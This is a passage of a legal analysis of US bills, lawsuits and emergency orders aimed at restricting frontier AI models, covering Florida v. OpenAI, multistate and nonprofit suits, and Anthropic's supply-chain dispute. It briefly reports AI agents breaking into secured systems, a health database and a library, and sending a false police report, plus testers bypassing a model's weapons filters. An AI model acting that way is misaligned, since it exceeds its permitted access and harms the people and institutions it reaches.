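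SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require the harm to come from a single incident, which suits a pandemic better than cybercrime. If criminals used a model to attack 40 companies and did $50 million of damage to each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the $1 billion threshold. A prosecutor could argue that the whole campaign was one incident, but legislators could avoid that dispute by writing the law to count related attacks together.

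### Other bills and their prospects

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that Congress has not enacted, is closer to a licensing system. It would require developers above a set level of computing power to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A company that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Government testers would probably discover the hypothetical model's capability, but the bill apparently requires developers only to take part in the tests before release, not to pass them.

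Other proposals would prohibit whole kinds of AI. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the criteria for "superintelligence" in the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, which include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did the latter in July, so a ban based on such criteria might affect existing models sooner than its title suggests. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Two other bills would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators, which would compensate the victims but not stop a model.

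None of the proposals made since the November election appears to have become a formal bill by the start of December. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to require more disclosure about AI systems that help build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Three other House members published an outline for another bill, and Lieu is drafting one on testing, audits and disclosure.

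The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That bill and the Kill Switch Act will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. If they lapse, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lieu and Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of one of the FRONTIER Act's committees, have both said they hope to pass legislation before then. From January the Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will be part of the House leadership, but President Trump could veto any bill.

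Some Republicans also object to giving the government any shutdown power. Senator John Kennedy wants the companies to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*. The breadth of the June order partly supports his concern about government control. But a company that controls its own switch can decide not to use it, and it would bear most of the cost of a shutdown, while the risk of leaving a model running would fall mostly on the public.

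## Asking a court for an injunction

Anyone with a legal claim against an AI developer can ask a judge to stop the developer's conduct, without waiting for Congress. In 2026, Florida, eight other states and four nonprofits asked courts to restrict the development of new AI models. No court appears to have ordered such restrictions by the start of December. In April, a San Francisco judge granted a much narrower order that kept one man off ChatGPT for about three weeks.

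### What a plaintiff must show

The plaintiff needs standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute. In federal court, this requires an injury that the defendant caused and that the judge can remedy. A future injury counts only if it is certainly impending or there is a substantial risk of it, so a federal judge would probably dismiss a lawsuit from a citizen who fears an AI-assisted pandemic. State courts set their own standing rules, and a state attorney general who enforces a statute normally doesn't have to prove an injury.

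The plaintiff must also identify a legal wrong, because selling something dangerous is not automatically unlawful. Most of the 2026 cases rely on consumer-protection statutes, which prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health.

To get an order before trial, the plaintiff usually also has to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not put right later. The exact test depends on the court and the plaintiff.

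| Who is asking | Chance of winning at trial | Harm in the meantime | What else the judge weighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in federal court, under *Winter* | Likely | Irreparable harm is likely | The hardship to each side and the public interest |
| A private plaintiff in Florida | A substantial likelihood | Irreparable harm is likely and money would not be an adequate remedy | The public interest |
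| Florida's Attorney General, on his own reading of the law | A substantial likelihood | No separate proof | Nothing further |
| A private plaintiff in California | A reasonable probability | Harm to the plaintiff compared with harm to the defendant | A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker one on the other |
| The Federal Trade Commission in federal court | The Commission's likelihood of ultimate success | No separate proof | Fairness to both sides and the public interest |

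The argument for relaxing the test for public officials is that when a legislature authorises injunctions against a practice, it has already decided that the practice harms the public. Florida appeal courts have presumed irreparable harm when counties sued to enforce their own ordinances. California's Supreme Court adopted a weaker presumption in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). If a public body will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, but the defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. A developer facing a halt to all its training could probably show such harm.

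Judge Richard Posner expressed the weighing of harms as a formula in a 1986 federal case, *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*. Let W be the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, A the harm that an order would avert in the meantime, and D the harm it would do to the defendant. The judge should grant the order if

W × A > (1 − W) × D, or equivalently W > D / (A + D)

Judges rarely calculate this way, but the formula shows why less burdensome orders are easier to get. If A and D are equal, the plaintiff needs a better than even chance of winning at trial. If D is a hundredth of A, a 1% chance is enough. *Winter* is stricter, because a plaintiff who will probably lose at trial generally can't get an injunction, however large the threatened harm. Some federal appeals courts, however, accept serious questions about the merits when the balance of hardship strongly favors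 the plaintiff.

Private plaintiffs may also have to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the judge was wrong to grant the order. California requires a bond from private plaintiffs but exempts public bodies, and Florida judges can waive it when the state is the plaintiff. The bond for a one-month halt at a frontier developer could exceed a nonprofit's total assets.

### Florida v. OpenAI

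Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Prosecutors had reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The complaint contains ten claims (Florida Attorney General, 2026). Four, brought under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, allege that OpenAI sold a dangerous product without adequate testing, misled the public about its safety and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The other six are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

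OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July. It argued that the claim about children's data depended on a federal privacy law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, although Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported on 14 September that Judge Aileen Cannon had rejected the argument and returned the case to the state court in Highlands County. The case was in federal court for about ten weeks, far longer than the June export-control shutdown lasted. In an emergency, a state could ask the federal judge for a short-term order in the meantime, but it would be asking a court that it says lacks jurisdiction.

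On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The broadest order it requested would stop the company from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval". Others would stop it from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, calling the product safe or giving it human attributes (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). Florida argues that it needs to show only a substantial likelihood of success, because it is using its police powers under a statute that expressly authorises injunctions (WPTV, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026).

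Much of the evidence consists of OpenAI's own warnings. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) quotes Uthmeier calling the motion a rare case in which the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*, the motion cites Paul Christiano, a new OpenAI board member, who thinks there is a meaningful risk that people will soon lose control of AI, with disastrous and permanent results. The motion also cites Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control.

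These statements are good evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. They do less to support a claim of deception, because a company that warns the Security Council about its technology isn't obviously hiding the risk. Florida can answer that parents deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT rely on the company's marketing, not on speeches at the United Nations.

The September motion also does not fully match the June complaint. The complaint's ten claims are mostly about self-harm, violence, compulsive use and children's data, and its final list of requests does not specifically mention new models. A temporary injunction normally protects the plaintiff until trial from the wrong alleged in the complaint. Florida's best link between the two filings is its allegation that OpenAI designs its product without adequate safety testing, which could extend to future versions. The state could also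 amend its complaint. The motion's requests about children and marketing are closer to the existing claims, so they have a better chance of being granted.

OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models, would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and wanted rules for the whole industry. The pause may make an injunction seem less urgent to a judge. However, a defendant that is free to resume usually can't defeat an injunction just by pausing, and Florida wants someone outside the company to decide when training restarts. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, and no ruling appears to have followed by the start of December.

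### Eight more states and the Federal Trade Commission

In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face intrusion. They said that OpenAI's failure to ensure its products' safety posed an imminent risk (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). According to the Iowa Attorney General's summary, they mainly demanded that OpenAI stop all tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. The letter was not binding, but a judge could enforce an order to stop those tests more easily than a ban on new models, because OpenAI knows which tests the order would cover.

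Six of those states, together with Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI on 14 October. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes claims of consumer deception and public nuisance. Among other things, the states want the courts to forbid OpenAI to develop self-improving models unless the company can ensure their alignment with human values. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) adds that some complaints ask for the deletion of personal information that OpenAI allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. Deleting that information would not necessarily require deleting a model.

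Each state filed in its own courts. If each of the eight judges independently had a 10% chance of granting the ban on self-improving models, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The real figure is probably lower, because the judges will see similar evidence and read each other's rulings. Orders from different judges could also conflict, with one approving a testing plan that another considers inadequate.

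The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could avoid that problem by suing once in federal court. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it seek a temporary injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is violating the law or is about to. The injunction ends if the FTC does not file its own administrative complaint within 20 days, or within a shorter period set by the judge. On 30 September, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An inquiry does not restrict a company, but the FTC can use it to demand documents.

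A developer might argue that the FTC must meet the full *Winter* test. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court required the National Labor Relations Board to meet that test because the Board's statute did not clearly set a different one. The FTC can reply that section 13(b) does describe a different test. The requirement that a violation be under way or imminent could be a greater obstacle. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a past violation was not enough. A developer that had already withdrawn a model could therefore argue that there was nothing left to enjoin.

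The FTC would also have to prove that the practice was deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Victims of a biological attack could not have avoided the injury, but the developer would argue that they were not injured as consumers.

### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. A proposed class action had sought something similar in 2023. It asked a federal court to freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products, and their development, until the company set up an independent council to approve their uses (Courthouse News, *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*), but no freeze followed.

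The new suit has far more incidents to rely on. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes agents that tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs object to the companies building ever more capable systems while acknowledging that they don't fully understand or reliably control them. The plaintiffs also object to the companies' growing use of AI to develop the next generation of AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

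California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can be unlawful because it violates another law, and here the plaintiffs cite public nuisance. California defines nuisance to include anything that is harmful to health or obstructs the free use of property. The plaintiffs allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems, according to the Associated Press report *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, published by Boston 25 News.

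The Unfair Competition Law is a clever choice for the nonprofits. A private plaintiff who sues directly for public nuisance must have suffered a special injury, different from the public's. The Unfair Competition Law instead requires the plaintiff to have lost money or property, and it covers a company that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice. The developers will presumably argue that the nonprofits are using the statute to get around the special-injury rule.

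The nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms that AI models could cause. That may give them standing in California, where the state's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that a group can rely on resources it diverted to counter a practice, not counting the cost of the lawsuit. A year later, the US Supreme Court ruled that an organisation cannot gain standing in federal court simply by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions, so the nonprofits have good reason to stay in state court.

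Courts disagree about how far public nuisance covers dangerous products. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. In August 2026 New Mexico won an order requiring Meta to pay $567 million to repair a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million penalty. All three cases concerned harm that had already occurred. The lead-paint judgment also depended on the companies having promoted the hazardous use, but no AI developer advertises its model for making weapons.

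The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Hayes's *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI* also lists a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The effect of any order would depend heavily on its wording. A ban on new models could still let developers repair the models they already sell, while a ban on all further development might stop Anthropic from training a better classifier after a jailbreak. The plaintiffs do not appear to have asked for a temporary injunction, so even if they win, an order could be years away.

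### Doe v. OpenAI

In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe got a temporary restraining order against OpenAI within three days of applying. According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write dozens of false psychological reports about her and to encode a death threat. OpenAI had banned his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and upheld the ban on appeal, but restored his access the next day. Police arrested him in January, and a court ordered his release two days before Doe applied.

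She asked the court to order OpenAI to block the man's access, stop him from opening new accounts, tell her if he tried to return, warn other potential victims and hand over his conversations. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered that the man's accounts stay suspended until a hearing on 6 May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported.

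Doe's case was easier than Florida's in almost every respect. She could name the person who threatened her and produce his messages. OpenAI's own systems had flagged him, so the judge did not have to assess a model. The order put almost no burden on the company, which had already agreed to suspend the accounts after her lawyers contacted it. Anyone at OpenAI could tell what the order required and check whether the company had complied.

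She also left the larger demands in her lawsuit out of her emergency application. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports that the lawsuit asks the court to order OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from offering therapy and to add safeguards against reinforcing delusions. A government plaintiff could likewise ask for a narrow order in the first week and argue about the whole model later.

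Even strong evidence can mislead when a court acts that quickly. Doe's lawyers pointed to a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation". Law professor Eugene Volokh suggests in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the title probably referred to the man's theories about sleep apnoea in pregnancy, not to a plan for violence. The other evidence against the man was serious, but this example shows why it is important to read a whole conversation before presenting it as proof.

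### Objections and replies

**Harm that has not happened.** Judges are reluctant to stop a business before it has injured anyone, but they sometimes do. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical-waste landfill and remove the waste because the site was highly likely to injure people. One judge wrote separately that courts should require a lower probability of harm when the potential harm is more severe. His view would help a plaintiff who fears a pandemic, but the majority's standard would not help much. The experts in that case could examine known chemicals at a particular site, whereas nobody can say how likely an AI-assisted attack is in the next year.

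A developer will argue that a person who builds a weapon is responsible for it, and that the company only supplied a general-purpose tool. OpenAI has said much the same about the Florida shooting. Doe's lawyers relied on a California rule that the duty of care includes not exposing people to unreasonable risk from other people's foreseeable conduct. A company that has tested its model for biological misuse, set a threshold for it and built filters against it would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. It could still argue that it took reasonable care, so the quality of its safeguards would be a central issue. A deception claim avoids much of this dispute, because the wrong is the false statement to customers, whether or not anyone later commits a crime.

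An injunction has to explain in reasonable detail what a company must do or stop doing, because a company that disobeys it can be in contempt of court. Florida's request for third-party guardrails and approval does not identify the third party or the standard for approval. The eight states' request is even vaguer, because there is no agreed test for alignment with human values. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court whose territory includes Florida threw out an FTC order that told a laboratory to make its data security reasonable without specifying how. A plaintiff can avoid this problem by naming the model version, the function to block, the tests to run and who will run them. The plaintiff should also name every company that controls the weights. West Virginia sued eight OpenAI entities, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

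Florida's statute provides for injunctions effective throughout the state, but OpenAI trains its models elsewhere. An injunction binds the defendant personally, so a court with jurisdiction over a company can sometimes control what it does in other places. It is much more doubtful that a Florida judge could use a Florida consumer law to halt research in California. A legally safer order would require OpenAI to get approval before offering a new model to people in Florida. That might change the company's behaviour everywhere, but if OpenAI withdrew from Florida instead, Floridians would be no safer from a weapon someone built in Ohio with the model's help. The nonprofits chose a better location, California, where at least four of the five developers have their headquarters.

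California courts can decline to grant an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would make them do a regulator's work. The developers will say that Congress should write the rules for AI, and a judge who hears one company's case can't easily regulate its competitors. However, courts usually decline in favour of an agency that has the power to act, and no agency has general authority over frontier models. Judges lack a safety engineer's expertise, but they can appoint independent experts and limit an order to facts those experts can test.

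Federal courts faced a similar difficulty when a mining company was discharging asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns' drinking water. In 1974 a trial judge ordered the plant to close immediately, but an appeals court let it reopen within days. The following year the full appeals court found that the fibres gave reasonable cause for medical concern but that nobody had proved an imminent danger, and it gave the company time to move its waste to land. A judge who is unsure how dangerous an AI model is may well set a deadline for better safeguards rather than order a shutdown.

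### A dangerous model that has harmed no one

Suppose a developer sells access to a hosted model. Government testers bypass its filters and find that it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a second team gets the same result. Nobody has misused the model yet.

A state attorney general or the FTC could easily establish standing to sue. An ordinary citizen would probably fail to establish it, and a nonprofit would have an arguable case for standing in California if it had spent money responding to the danger.

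The legal wrong would be the hardest element to establish, because no federal statute prohibits selling a model with this capability. The best claim would be deception, if the developer had told customers that its safeguards reliably block help with weapons and its own tests showed otherwise. A developer that had published its doubts would be much harder to sue for deception. An attorney general could also claim that selling the model with weak safeguards is unfair, but Florida's statute excludes claims for personal injury or death, and the developer would argue that this is such a claim. A nuisance claim would avoid the exclusion, but the state would have to persuade the judge to act before the nuisance exists.

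Under *Winter*, the plaintiff would have to show that irreparable harm is likely before trial. A pandemic would clearly be irreparable, but a test result can't establish that one is likely before trial. The case could therefore depend on the presumption for public officials.

The cost of the order would matter just as much. In an earlier hypothetical example, a month's suspension cost $500 million and removed 30% of the risk of a $100 billion harm, while blocking one dangerous function cost $50 million and removed 20%. If the chance of the harm that month is 2%, suspension averts an expected $600 million and the narrower order $400 million. Posner's formula then gives the chance of winning at trial that a plaintiff would need:

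Suspension: W > 500 / (600 + 500) ≈ 45%

Blocking the function: W > 50 / (400 + 50) ≈ 11%

A plaintiff with a claim this uncertain would struggle to reach 45% but might well reach 11%. It should therefore ask for the narrower order, such as a stricter biology filter on the named model until independent testers confirm that the bypass no longer works. The public interest would also favour that order, because hospitals and network defenders could keep using the rest of the model. If a rival's model gave the same help to anyone who asked, the order would avert much less harm and both percentages would rise.

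The balance is different if the developer plans to publish the weights. A two-week restraining order would only delay publication, but if the court refuses one, copies of the model could spread that no court could ever recall. The plaintiff would still have to identify a legal wrong, and a developer that has not yet released a model may not have misled anyone about it. Florida's and California's consumer statutes both allow injunctions against violations that a company is about to commit, so a state could seek one before publication. It would have to persuade a judge that publishing those weights would be unlawful, and no American court appears to have decided that question.

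## Defending the order when the developer challenges it

A developer that challenges an emergency order will usually attack the agency's legal power first, and then its reasons, its procedure and the order's effect on speech and property. Judges considered most of these objections in 2026, when Anthropic sued over a different measure, the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had made the designation after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another statute.

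### Whether the statute covers the model

An agency has only the powers Congress gave it. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means and no longer defer to an agency's reading just because the wording is ambiguous. They are especially wary of agencies that find large new powers in old statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress.

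An emergency does not relax this rule. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC used a 1944 statute on disease control to ban landlords from evicting tenants. In 2021 the Supreme Court let a ruling against the ban take effect, reasoning that even a strong public interest in fighting the virus did not allow the agency to act without authority.

The Court also read the International Emergency Economic Powers Act narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (20 February 2026). It held 6–3 that the President's emergency power to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough.

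A developer would argue that the June export order had the same defect. Congress wrote the export law for goods and technology that go to foreigners, and the Commerce Department used it in a way that took a product away from Americans. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a general approval scheme for AI models would need new legislation because of the major questions doctrine.

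The government can reply that these statutes are meant for stopping transactions. The emergency-powers Act lists blocking and prohibiting transactions but doesn't mention tariffs, so a stop order is closer to its text than a tax on imports. A letter to one company about two models is also a much smaller claim of power than tariffs on imports from most of the world. These replies work best for a short order against one model. They would probably fail if the department sent similar letters to every developer, because it would then be running a licensing system that Congress has not enacted. They also don't establish that using a hosted model is an export, which is the harder problem for an order like the one in June.

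### Reasons and secret evidence

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can set aside an agency's action as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The judge considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so the agency's lawyers can't supply better ones later.

Most export-control decisions are exempt from this review, because the Export Control Reform Act excludes the functions that officials exercise under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's main rules on procedure and judicial review. Anthropic therefore couldn't have won simply by arguing that the June order was arbitrary. It could have raised constitutional claims, or argued that the exemption doesn't protect an order that falls outside the export law. The second argument rarely succeeds, because the developer has to show that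 the agency plainly exceeded its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass". Even with the exemption, an agency should still write down its reasons. A judge who hears a constitutional claim can look at evidence beyond the agency's own file.

Secret evidence creates a practical problem as well as a legal one, because the developer may be the only party able to notice that the testers used the wrong version of the model or mistook a harmless answer for a dangerous one. The government will say that disclosure could expose intelligence sources or give attackers instructions. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that a company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence against it, but not the classified evidence. This rule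 shouldn't burden the government much in a jailbreak case, because the developer needs the details to repair the model anyway.

An agency should also try to win without its secret evidence. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, it did not rely on the classified material the government had filed.

If the agency made a mistake, the judge doesn't have to cancel the order. In three cases about national-security designations, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors and left the designations in force while the government corrected them. An agency defending the suspension of a dangerous model should ask for the same treatment from the start and present evidence of what would happen if the model returned. The Pentagon asked for it in the Anthropic case, but the judge refused because the errors went beyond procedure and the government had shown no harm from the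 five months when her earlier injunction blocked the designation.

### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the extent to which extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of that procedure. A company normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the government acts, but an emergency can justify acting first.

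The best precedent for an emergency order is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). Congress had told inspectors to halt surface mining immediately if it endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The Supreme Court upheld this power, even though inspectors would sometimes make mistakes. It stressed that the law defined the danger by objective criteria, that an operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and that a court could then review the decision.

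The June export order had none of these protections. Anthropic says officials gave it 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat. The letter set no date for a hearing. The government could have argued that a public jailbreak of a powerful cyber model was an emergency, but it would have had to explain why it couldn't share the evidence that afternoon.

National security alone does not excuse the government from giving a company notice and a chance to respond. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's decision to label Hesai, a technology company, a "Chinese military company". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the Anthropic case explains that the appeals court required advance notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing, unless the government showed a particular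 need for urgency.

Notice can also prevent an embarrassing mistake. The Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic assumed that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed in court that it can't access its models once they are on the Pentagon's systems, and the government stopped relying on that assumption.

The earlier hypothetical figures show how little a short notice period may cost. A 30-day suspension that averts $600 million of expected harm averts about $20 million a day, and a mistaken suspension costs $500 million. A day's notice is worthwhile if the chance that the developer's reply exposes a decisive mistake is more than

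20 million / 500 million = 4%

This assumes the danger is the same every day. If the developer plans to publish the weights that evening, a day's notice could make the order useless, so the agency should issue it before giving notice.

### Speech

Courts have often treated computer code as a form of expression. Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the rules unlawfully restrained speech before publication. The court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the larger panel never ruled. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the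 law behind the injunction targeted what the program did.

The closest case on weapons is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. He relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly authorises injunctions against disclosing nuclear secrets. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether he was right. No comparable statute covers AI models. As in *Progressive*, the government would also find an order harder to defend if the same help were already available elsewhere, for example from a rival's model.

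*TikTok v. Garland* is more recent and more useful to the government. The Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or withdraw it from the US market burdened speech. It still upheld the law because Congress had acted to keep China from collecting Americans' data, not because of what users said. However, the Court emphasised that its decision was narrow. Congress had passed the law itself after long study, whereas an AI order might rest on a few days' work by one agency.

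The speech objection is probably strongest for published weights, because an order against them forbids publication in advance. However, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Their distinction is sensible, since programmers read one another's code but hardly anyone reads a model's billions of weights for their meaning. No court has settled the question. An agency can reduce the risk that the objection succeeds by restricting only the weights file and leaving the developer free to publish papers about the model.

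For hosted models, the developer can argue that users have a right to receive the answers. Courts are only beginning to consider this argument. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Even if answers are speech, an order that blocks working attack code or laboratory instructions for a weapon is much easier to defend than one that withdraws the whole model, including its answers about politics and poetry. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. AI developers are unlikely to concede this.

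A free speech objection is weakest against a ban on training, because the ban restricts the use of computers before the model has produced anything for the public. The government should not extend the ban to discussing or publishing research. Mark and Scher expect courts to presume that a ban on publishing AI research is unconstitutional unless the government can prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

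### Property and compensation

The government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A developer that claims the order is a taking normally seeks money afterwards, so a court seldom has reason to lift the order on this ground, though the government has reason to budget for compensation.

If officials seized a model's weights for the government's own use, the developer would have a strong takings claim. A suspension lets the developer keep the weights and only restricts their use, so judges usually apply *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. A company that trained a model while publicly warning that such models could be catastrophic would struggle to argue that it never expected regulation.

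Temporary restrictions are less likely than permanent ones to require the government to pay compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer can reasonably argue that a frontier model, unlike land, is no longer valuable after 32 months. If a model earned most of its revenue in its first six months, a 60-day suspension during that period could cost the developer about a third of that revenue.

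The government can also rely on the exception for nuisances. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state need not compensate a landowner for banning a use that nuisance or property law already prohibited. Nobody has a right to help with a biological weapon, so the government should owe no compensation for blocking that function. The exception is less convincing when the order also stops millions of harmless uses, so the risk of owing compensation is another reason to prefer a narrow order.

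### When a state issues the order

A developer can also argue that federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a state's order. Congress can override state law expressly, or by regulating a field so fully that states can't regulate it too. Federal law also prevails if a company can't obey both federal and state law, or if the state's rule obstructs Congress's purpose.

As of the start of December 2026, this objection is weak against a general consumer-protection case like Florida's, because no federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but a president can't override state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The voluntary testing scheme can't override state law without that authority either.

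Developers might argue that the federal government has decided a model is safe enough to sell. The Commerce Department's letter of 30 June lifted a licence requirement for Fable 5, but it didn't give Anthropic a federal right to sell the model. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not stop an injured person's family from suing under state law. A state should still exempt federal agencies' use of the model, since states can't directly regulate the federal government's operations. The developers' argument would be much stronger if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its limits on state law.

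### Anthropic and the supply-chain designation

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply the models without restrictions.

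Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon wrote its four-page justification the following Monday and formally designated the company on Tuesday, under two statutes with different procedures for challenging a designation in court.

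| | Case in California | Case in the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Emergency ruling | 26 March: preliminary injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: designation stays in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
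| Speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice first | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |

Judge Rita Lin issued the California injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her saying the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. She called the government's measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The injunction didn't require the Pentagon to keep buying Anthropic's products.

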